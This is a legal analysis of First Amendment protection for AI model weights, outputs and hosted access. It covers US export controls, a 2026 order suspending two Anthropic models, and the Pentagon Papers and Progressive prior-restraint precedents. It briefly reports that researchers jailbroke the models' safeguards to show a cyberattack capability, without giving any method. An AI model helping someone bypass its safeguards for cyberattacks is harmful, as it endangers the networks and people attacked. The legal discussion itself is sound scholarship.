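People who choose the documents used to train a model sometimes express opinions through their choices. A developer might remove racist material, for example, or include more writing from poor countries. Many developers also write documents describing the values a model should have. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that a law regulating the contents of those documents would raise First Amendment problems. That seems right, because people write such documents in ordinary language to express views about how a model should behave.

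A ban on releasing weights is different from a law that dictates editorial choices. The Florida and Texas laws barred platforms from removing certain posts. A capability threshold would leave the researcher free to choose her training documents, and she could still publish them or a list of them, subject to copyright. This is only a partial answer, because the government could not defend a ban on a newspaper by saying that the editor was still free to choose the articles.

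The better objection is that someone using the researcher's model sees only its answers and may have no idea which documents influenced them. Newspaper readers, by contrast, see the editor's selection, people who watched the parade in *Hurley* saw which groups were marching, and users of a social media feed see which posts are near the top. It is therefore less clear that the weights present the researcher's editorial judgment to anyone. Users would notice if the Fox News model consistently gave conservative answers, so Paradis's argument is strongest for models whose makers deliberately gave them a point of view.

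*Moody* is also weaker support than it first appears. Barthold acknowledges that the passage on editorial judgment was not strictly necessary to the ruling. That passage had only five votes, including that of Justice Barrett, who asked in a separate opinion whether a company that let a large language model decide which posts were hateful would still be making "an inherently expressive choice". Justice Kagan also set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own.

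Lower courts have begun to draw finer distinctions. A federal judge in San Jose protected platforms' decisions to block posts but not their recommendations, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticised the decision. A court following that approach might protect a developer's decision to exclude documents from the training data but not the weights that an automated process derived from the rest. That would support part of Paradis's premise but not his conclusion.

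### What better interpretability would change

The argument that nobody can read weights may weaken as interpretability researchers learn more about how models produce their answers. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported finding millions of patterns inside one of the company's models that matched recognisable ideas, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge. However, they had studied the model's activity while it ran, which is still far from reading the weights file as a programmer reads source code.

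Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin explaining a medium-sized model. In 2025, Mark and Scher still described the internals of AI models as largely a mystery. But if software could in a few years turn a weights file into an accurate explanation of how the model finds flaws in computer systems, a researcher who published the weights could say she was publishing a discovery that her colleagues could read.

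Being able to learn from a file of model weights would not by itself make the file speech. People can learn from taking apart the padlock in Orin Kerr's example, but the padlock is not speech. Biologists can read a cow's genome with the right equipment, but selling a cow is not speech either. Better interpretability would help the researcher's case only if scientists used published weights to communicate discoveries to each other.

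The ability to identify what each part of a model does could have a larger effect on tailoring. If engineers could find and permanently remove the parts that make attacks possible, a developer could offer to publish the rest, and the government would have to explain why it still needed to ban the whole file. Regulators might also be tempted to prohibit particular ideas inside a model. A rule against weights that "contain knowledge of" a certain attack would look much more like censorship than a rule based on how many systems the model can break into.

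### Whether outputs are speech

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a model's outputs are generally not anyone's protected expression, even though people can read them, which makes them look more like speech than the model's weights do. A video game designer wants to convey a particular story, but a general AI model is meant to answer almost any question, including many that its makers know nothing about. ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is.

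They agree that the government cannot control outputs however it likes. For example, they think a law forbidding AI systems from criticising the government would be unconstitutional. They see models as tools that people can use for expression, and think the First Amendment gives such tools some protection, but less than it gives speech itself.

Mark and Scher are more sympathetic to the user's claim. Someone who asks a model to draft a political leaflet intends to communicate, even if the wording surprises them. They admit that the claim is harder to support as AI agents do things their users never planned. The First Amendment protects burning a flag in protest but not accidentally dropping one into a fire. Still, they doubt that a court would accept that a user had generated speech "unintentionally".

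Barthold first appeals to readers' rights, citing *Lamont*, the communist propaganda case, in which the Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive foreign publications. He also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), which reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for books whose contents they did not know, they would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would have less to read. Barthold thinks vague duties on AI companies would similarly restrict the information available to their users.

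The weakness in Barthold's argument is that people wrote the publications in both cases. He replies that the effect on the reader matters, wherever the information came from. Mark and Scher answer that the sound of a falling tree does not become speech because someone hears it. Barthold is most convincing about laws that control which political opinions a chatbot gives. It is much less obvious that a reader has the same interest in working attack code that an agent runs before anyone reads it.

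Courts have said little so far. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. According to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the outputs were speech "at this stage". She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the outputs. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) therefore overstates the ruling. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

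A Minnesota lawsuit may produce a clearer answer. The state banned AI "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company claimed that the ban was a content-based restriction on speech and was too broad, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

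Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue. He did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). But his order described the law as a choice to prohibit "the provision of AI tools" to people who make nudified images (quoted in Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). A government defending a ban on weights would probably use similar language.

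xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on October 2. A temporary order is not a final ruling that AI images are speech. OpenAI is also relying on the First Amendment in a lawsuit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her reply to that defence.

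### Protecting users but not the file

Even if weights are not speech, restricting them may burden people who use a model to speak or learn. Rozenshtein accepts this possibility. He writes that the government could not simply ban the sale of a video game, even though he does not consider the object code on the disc to be speech, because players have a right to the game and need the code to play it. Conway's ruling on chatbot outputs similarly let the company assert its users' rights without deciding that the company had any of its own.

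Rozenshtein argues that this usually does not create a right to publish weights, because most people use models that stay on a company's servers. If a treaty also banned hosted access, users could argue that it had taken away the tool entirely.

Hosted access is not a perfect substitute, though. A journalist may not want to send confidential documents to a company's servers, and a dissident may worry that the company will hand over her prompts. The provider can also refuse a request or withdraw the model. A court that cared about users' rights would have to ask whether hosted access met their needs in practice, and the answer might differ for a journalist and someone who wants help with a cover letter.

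Rozenshtein recognises one further exception. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the act of publishing would express a message, and *O'Brien*, the draft card case, would apply. But O'Brien lost, and a government with a good reason to restrict the weights would probably win too.

### A release ban under three tests

Suppose Congress carries out a treaty by making it a crime to publish the weights of any model that can break into a set share of test computer networks without human help. Developers may still offer hosted access to these models. A researcher's model exceeds the threshold, and she challenges the law before publishing the weights.

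If weights are not speech and the law does not burden users' rights, the court would ask only whether the law is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and would almost certainly uphold the ban. The government would not need to prove that the model was likely to cause an attack, or that Congress had chosen a sensible threshold. Nor would it matter that hospitals could use the model to repair their own systems. The main exception would be a law that singled out models because of the political views in their output.

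Preventing attacks on computer networks is an important government interest, and the threshold measures what the model does when someone runs it, regardless of any ideas it might convey. But under intermediate scrutiny, the government would also need evidence that the danger was real and that the ban would reduce it. That would be difficult to show if an equally capable foreign model were already available.

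The government would also have to show that it had considered milder measures. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from abortion clinic entrances, because the state had not seriously tried less intrusive ways of keeping the entrances clear. Here the researcher might propose giving the weights to approved scientists under a confidentiality agreement. A ban would probably survive if it had a high threshold, was supported by good test results and allowed continued hosted access, but probably not if the threshold was so low that it covered ordinary security tools.

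Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein are confident that SB 1047 would have passed this test. Their argument supports the researcher's opponents, but the California bill was more flexible than the ban in this example. It let developers release a model after certifying that it was reasonably safe, and it addressed disasters on the scale of mass casualties. A court might be less likely to uphold a ban by Congress on every model that could break into a poorly protected office network.

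If Paradis is right and strict scrutiny applies, even a carefully written ban could fail. The interest in protecting hospitals is compelling, but the government might have to explain why it could not instead delay publication until hospitals had repaired the flaws, or require the researcher to remove the most dangerous abilities first. The government's best answer would be that people can often restore abilities a developer has removed, and that nobody can recall the weights after publication. This argument might justify a temporary ban on a model that had broken into well-defended systems. A permanent ban based on a general capability score would be much harder to defend.

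Paradis does not think strict scrutiny would always defeat a restriction, especially in national security cases. He also accepts that lawmakers could target particular hazardous uses, including AI systems that generate instructions for making illegal drugs. His position would leave the government some power over dangerous models, but lawmakers would have to explain much more precisely what they were restricting and why.

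The type of danger could matter as much as the status of weights. If the threshold measured how well a model explained how to produce a deadly virus, the government's concern would be the information a criminal received, because he would have to read and understand the explanation before he could use it. A court that treated a model's explanations as protected information might apply strict scrutiny even if it thought the weights themselves were merely a tool. The hacking model is easier to regulate because it can attack a hospital without conveying information to anyone.

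All this assumes the law punishes people after they publish. If officials had to approve each release in advance, the researcher could also challenge that requirement as a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think courts would treat such a scheme as an "administrative" prior restraint and probably allow it if it had adequate procedures. Vagle wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) that it remained unclear whether weights are speech, but recommended that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway.

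## The 2025 rule on model weights and the 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American officials have tried twice to control AI models through export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, but only if the developers kept them private. In June 2026 the department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, whose weights the company had never released. Neither measure stopped anyone from publishing weights, so neither forced a court to decide whether weights are speech, though a customer did sue over the 2026 order.

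### The exemption for published weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added category 4E091 to the export control list. The category covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses and whose developers do not publish the weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS feared that such models would help amateurs develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. One of its examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could suggest laboratory protocols and help users fix their mistakes.

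Exporters needed a licence to send these weights abroad, unless the recipient was based in one of a list of favoured countries and stored them securely. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also covered weights that developers produced in foreign data centres using advanced chips subject to American export law.

The 2025 rule exempted open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* noted. Open releases also loosened the control on closed models because, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the controlled category excluded any model trained with less computing than the most advanced published model. If someone openly released a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a competitor's private model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence.

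BIS justified the exemption by writing that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind. *The Open Weight Paradox*, which quotes this passage, argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That criticism is fair if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from hostile governments, which can download any published model. But the exemption also let the rule avoid the hardest First Amendment questions, because a researcher who wanted to post her weights for everyone did not need a licence. The rule restricted transfers of private files to chosen recipients, much like the arms export rules in the Chi Mak case.

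Developers had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in a May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the department had only begun to rescind the rule and that it was still legally in effect. Many accounts treat it as repealed because of the 2025 announcement. In February 2026, BIS sent White House reviewers a final rule rescinding parts of the 2025 rule, but withdrew the submission in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the 2025 rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

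### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 is more capable at cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 is the version for the general public. Within days, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

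At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

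The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had often used such notices to restrict chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this notice's breadth unprecedented, because it covered foreigners from every country.

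On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington (Legion LegalTech v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225). *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction.

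A week later the department dropped the licence requirement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Fable 5 came back on June 30 or July 1, depending on the account.

No ruling on Legion's claims appears to have been reported. Once the models were back, Legion no longer needed an injunction, and the government could argue that the case was moot. But in FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. Legion could make a similar argument, since the department apparently withdrew its demand without conceding that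 it had lacked the power to make it.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The reported claims in Legion's complaint are statutory. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. According to Rasser, Legion also argued that Congress must clearly authorise any power this important, a principle known as the major questions doctrine.

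The central dispute is over what counts as an export. Exports include sending an item abroad and, under the deemed export rule, a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives such a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who only sends a prompt and gets an answer does not, because the customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In 2016 BIS said that merely potential access to technology did not count, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

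The department could answer that customers can copy a model without seeing it. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay replies that people can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. Distillation is probably more practical than that comparison suggests. But because it needs so many answers, it would be a much better reason to limit bulk use than to cut off a few Canadian programmers.

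Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested a different theory. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. A model's answer explaining how to build that software might therefore itself be an export. This theory avoids the problem with "release", since the customer plainly receives the answer. But it doesn't fit the letter very well, because the letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any category of answers.

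It would also weaken the government's constitutional position. Officials can ask for intermediate scrutiny if they say they are regulating a computing service, but if they say they are stopping a foreign student in California from reading an explanation, they are restricting information because of its content.

Other details suggest the department was stretching its authority. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence uses in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered Canadians drafting legal software. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign use of controlled technology over the internet. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a gap in the existing law. The bill's passage is only modest evidence of a gap, because legislators also pass bills to confirm powers an agency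 already has.

The 2025 weights rule would not have helped the department much. The Harvard essay assumes the government had rescinded the rule, and even if its category 4E091 was still in force, it covered weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

### The Berman Amendment

If the export statute did not authorise the order, the government might have turned to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. But since 1988 the Berman Amendment has barred presidents from using that act to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. In 1994 Congress extended the protection to such materials in any format or medium of transmission.

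Users have relied on this amendment successfully. In 2020 the first Trump administration invoked the emergency act to restrict TikTok, and three people who made videos for the app sued. In Marland v. Trump, a federal judge in Pennsylvania found that the restrictions probably violated the amendment and blocked them.

Legion makes a similar argument about Fable 5 in its complaint. The model's answers are informational in the ordinary sense, and a contract it drafts is as readable as a book. But Treasury's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, and Fable 5 composes an answer after a user asks for it. Treasury's reading would give the government a respectable defence, although a judge could reject it as too narrow.

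More basically, the Berman Amendment restricts the emergency act but not the export statute cited in the letter, so it matters mainly if the government needs a second source of authority. In an act implementing an AI treaty, Congress could also define hosted access as an export, exclude model outputs from the amendment and clearly authorise emergency orders. That would defeat nearly all of Legion's statutory arguments, and a customer in Legion's position would then have to rely on the Constitution.

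### Why a customer sued

Anthropic had the most obvious grievance, but it also had good reasons to negotiate. It called the order a probable misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access quickly, which required the department's cooperation. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over separate sanctions, which a judge later ruled were illegal retaliation for the company's criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Anthropic had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, so a broad attack on that power would have been awkward.

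Legion, which had less to lose, told the court that the shutdown was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business and claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. In the 1990s, software companies lobbied hard against the encryption rules, but the court challenges came from two academics, Bernstein and Junger, and an engineer, Karn. If AI developers also prefer lobbying to lawsuits under a treaty, customers and academics may have to bring the constitutional challenges.

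### The right to receive information

Under Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), Americans have their own First Amendment right to receive information, so a customer does not have to show that Anthropic was speaking.

Corliss Lamont, a writer and pamphleteer, challenged the law on communist propaganda from abroad after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review* and sent him a card to return if he wanted it. The Post Office treated his lawsuit as a request for the mail and stopped holding it, so the lower court dismissed the case as moot. The Supreme Court still ruled for him without dissent. Justice Douglas thought the card would deter people from reading, especially teachers and public officials, who might fear the consequences of asking for something the government had labelled propaganda.

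The government had argued that the Constitution did not protect foreign governments' propaganda. Justice Brennan answered in a separate opinion that the people suing were Americans who wanted to read it, and that their own claim to the right was enough. An American could likewise claim a right to receive Fable 5's answers even if neither the model nor its developer has a right to send them.

The June order affected Legion's programmers in Canada, who have no First Amendment rights of their own under the Supreme Court's 2020 decision on foreign affiliates. A Chinese graduate student in California on a student visa does have those rights, and the order barred her directly, so she might have been a better plaintiff than Legion.

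American citizens are a harder case because the order did not mention them. The government could say that Anthropic chose to shut them out. Legion argued that the company "took no independent action" and obeyed under threat of enforcement, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion's argument seems right if officials knew that Anthropic could not check nationality. A library ordered to exclude foreigners immediately, with no way to identify them, would have to close to everyone.

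But Lamont might not decide the case. People wrote the *Peking Review*, and courts have not settled whether a machine's answers deserve the same protection. Legion could also still use Anthropic's other models. And the government would surely cite Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which the Supreme Court accepted that American professors had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist whom the government refused to admit, but upheld the refusal because officials had given a legitimate reason. Mandel was an immigration case, though, and courts are unusually deferential to the government on immigration.

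### The security case and its critics

The administration described the order as an emergency measure. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and that the result amounted to "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

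If Sacks was right about the danger, speed was a reasonable priority, because a criminal can use a working jailbreak the same day and customers can usually manage with another model for a few days. Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

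In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Noble and McSherry (2026) criticised the order, comparing it to the encryption controls of the 1990s and arguing that people need access to AI tools to speak freely. The comparison is imperfect because Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his code, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret. The argument about access is better because it rests on what users do with the model, so a court would not have to accept that "code is speech". EFF also objected that the government had singled out one company while leaving comparable models under a voluntary scheme, but accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation.

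*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* reports that other critics called the order "a prior restraint on expression". If a court agreed that the First Amendment covered hosted access, the letter would be hard to defend as a licensing scheme, because it set no standard that Anthropic could meet to get a licence and the reported terms included no promise of a prompt decision or court review. Congress has exempted most decisions under the export statute from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a constitutional claim might be one of the few that a court could hear.

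Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it used nationality to decide who could use the models. A jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital is also dangerous when an American uses it. The order applied to foreigners because export law does, and it protected against American criminals only because Anthropic cut off everyone's access. Officials could reasonably say that hostile governments were the greater threat, but that would not explain why the order also barred Canadians.

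The June 30 agreement is also awkward for the government. If monitoring, reporting and work on standards were enough to make the models safe, a court would ask why the department had not started with those measures. The government could answer that Anthropic would have refused them without the pressure of a shutdown. That answer would be plausible if the government could document the refusal, and Sacks's account suggests that it might try.

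### What a hosted model makes possible

The government could withdraw Fable 5 with one letter because every copy that customers used was on servers under Anthropic's control, and it could allow the model back just as easily. It could not have withdrawn an open-weight model this way, because people who had already downloaded the model would have kept their copies.

A treaty drafter has practical reasons to concentrate on hosted models. A few companies control access, they can add safeguards when someone finds a jailbreak, and a regulator does not have to stop anyone from publishing a file. The case for drastic measures is also weaker for hosted models. Courts have accepted that the permanence of an online release can justify caution, as the Fifth Circuit did with the printable gun files, but a company can patch a hosted model or suspend particular users' access.

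American export policy has so far been stricter with models offered online than with published weights, although online access is easier to correct. If a researcher offered her hacking model through a web page, the department could try to shut the page using its theory from June. She could rely on the exemption for published technology in section 734.7 if she instead posted the weights without restrictions. A developer worried about sudden orders might see that as a reason to publish, although few companies would give away an expensive model for that reason.

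A treaty could close this gap by covering both forms, but it would then restrict publication directly, which the 2025 rule and the June order did not do. A customer under a general ban could also argue that the government had taken away every comparable model, which Legion could not argue. The right to receive information would then carry more weight.

The administration has since returned to a voluntary approach. In August 2026 it introduced a framework for reviewing certain closed models before release, but did not disclose the terms, the participating companies or the legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling on whether the government may restrict access to a model.

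## The Pentagon Papers and The Progressive: stopping publication of dangerous information

A paper only explains something, so banning the researcher's paper would mean stopping her from explaining it. The Commerce Department could not describe that as limiting access to a service, as it could with its Fable 5 order. The closest American precedent is a 1979 court order that kept a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The judge relied on two Supreme Court decisions, even though publishers had won both.

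### Near v. Minnesota and the troopship

In the autumn of 1927, a Minneapolis newspaper called The Saturday Press reported that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in the city and that the police chief had corrupt dealings with gangsters. It also attacked the mayor, the county attorney and Jews in general. The county attorney sued under a 1925 state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge permanently barred the publishers from producing such a newspaper, and they risked a year in jail if they disobeyed. To avoid the order, they would have had to prove that their charges were true and published with good motives.

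In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down, and Chief Justice Hughes called this procedure "of the essence of censorship." The vote was five to four, according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. Officials who thought a newspaper had lied about them could sue for libel afterwards.

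He added that the protection was not unlimited. In wartime, a government could stop people from obstructing military recruitment or from revealing troopship sailing dates or the number and location of troops. He also listed obscenity and incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government by force as exceptions. None of this applied to The Saturday Press, so the list was not part of the ruling, but judges have used the troopship example as a benchmark ever since. It is a demanding benchmark because an enemy could use a published sailing date to sink the ship almost immediately, without further research.

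### What the justices decided about the Pentagon Papers

In June 1971, the New York Times and then the Washington Post began publishing a classified 47-volume Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after oral argument.

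In an unsigned opinion only a few sentences long, the Court repeated that prior restraints carry "a heavy presumption" of invalidity and held that the government had not met its burden. The Court did not say what would meet that burden. Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion.

Justice Stewart wrote the test that lawyers usually quote. He agreed with the executive that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice White, the only justice who joined his opinion, was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests, and he still voted for the newspapers. Under this test, the government cannot stop publication just by showing that serious harm is probable.

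Stewart's words had only two votes, though Mark and Scher attribute them to the unsigned opinion, which would make them the Court's own test. They still matter because three other justices would have been at least as strict. Justices Black and Douglas would have allowed no such restraints on the press. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship. He objected that the government had said only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. Even so, he was willing to suppose that a government might, even in peacetime, suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

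The decision gives less protection against an act of Congress than against a president acting alone. White voted as he did partly because no law authorised an injunction. Stewart noted that nobody had asked the Court to apply a specific law, and Justice Marshall thought the Court should not grant a power that Congress had twice refused to create. A statute implementing an AI treaty would remove that objection, so the researcher could not count on all six votes. The three dissenters would have deferred much more to the executive. Justice Harlan wanted judges to check only that the subject fell within the president's foreign relations power and that the head of the responsible department had personally found irreparable harm.

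### Howard Morland's article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons. In February 1979 he finished an article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had worked out the hydrogen bomb's design from unclassified publications, interviews and educated guesses. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, wanted to show that the government's secrecy system was oppressive and did not work.

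The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Knoll told them he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's limited background could have found out such an important secret so easily. The magazine refused the rewrite, and the government sued on March 8.

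The Pentagon Papers were government documents that someone had leaked, whereas Morland had written the article himself. The government's claim over it came from the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts a category of information called Restricted Data. The act defines this as "all data concerning" any of three subjects, except what the government has declassified:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
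- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The definition applies no matter who produced the data or whether an official has ever seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The act punishes anyone who discloses it with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government ask a court to stop the disclosure in advance.

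This is extremely broad. In a 2005 article that Mark and Scher quote, Morland pointed out that the act covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture. Read literally, it restricts discussion of what he considers the only public policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk.

### Why Judge Warren stopped the article

The case went to Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee. He blocked publication temporarily on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that barred the magazine from printing the secret parts while the lawsuit continued.

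In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) first had to decide whether the design Morland described was still secret. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal it. The defence submitted an affidavit from Theodore Postol that used one of Bethe's published articles as a source. Warren accepted that parts of the design had appeared in scattered places, but found that nobody had publicly put all of it together correctly. He gave Morland some credit, since it took skill to ask the right questions and recognise which facts mattered.

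Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build the bomb sooner. He did not consider it a "do-it yourself" guide, because a country would still need a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who did not fully account for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. The idea seems elementary now, but for about a year no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake.

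He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why they threatened security, and no specific statute had covered them. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. That was a weak answer to Knoll, who wanted to prove that an outsider could discover the secret. He could hardly do that without printing what Morland had found. It would be an even weaker answer to the researcher, because other scientists cannot check her method without the details.

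Warren seems to have decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He concluded that the article was comparable to reporting troop movements in wartime and that the government had met Stewart's test.

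The government does not seem to have met Stewart's test. Warren found that the article "could" help a country move faster and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. He also found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up other countries' work. He moved from "could" to "will" by treating the acceleration itself as the damage, even though a hydrogen bomb might not appear for years. Stewart had asked whether disclosure would "surely" do harm, and Warren omitted "surely" when he restated the test.

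An arms control official also argued for the government that publication would conflict with American non-proliferation policy, including policy adopted in a treaty, according to excerpts in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Warren based the injunction on the Atomic Energy Act and the danger of the bomb, and said that the danger would have been enough even without the act. He did not treat a treaty as a separate reason for the injunction.

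### Reports on a library shelf

The magazine soon had new evidence that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which then sat for years on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three concepts it considered essential to the hydrogen bomb.

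Knoll said in a recording archived by MPR (1979) that Joe Manning, a reporter for the Milwaukee Sentinel, had also written about thermonuclear weapons after a week of research in public libraries. The court order barred Knoll from even saying whether Manning's article was accurate.

Warren's June 1979 opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* kept the injunction in place. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the Los Alamos reports, but he held that an official mistake did not put them in the public domain. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as too speculative to confirm anything. He cited a case for the idea that only official disclosure makes a secret public, but that case involved a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, which Morland had not.

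The ruling should worry anyone who works from open sources, because it would let the government suppress an accurate summary of facts already published in several places if nobody else had combined them. Many useful papers on AI training do roughly this kind of combining, testing several published ideas together and reporting which work.

### Why no appeals court ruled

In late June, a Seventh Circuit judge refused in part to speed up the magazine's appeal, and the hearing remained set for September 10. On July 2, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to order an earlier date in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979). The justices said Morland and the magazine had taken almost three months to prepare their own brief and had raised their free speech argument for a faster hearing too late, so they had given up any right to one. The Court did not consider whether the injunction was constitutional.

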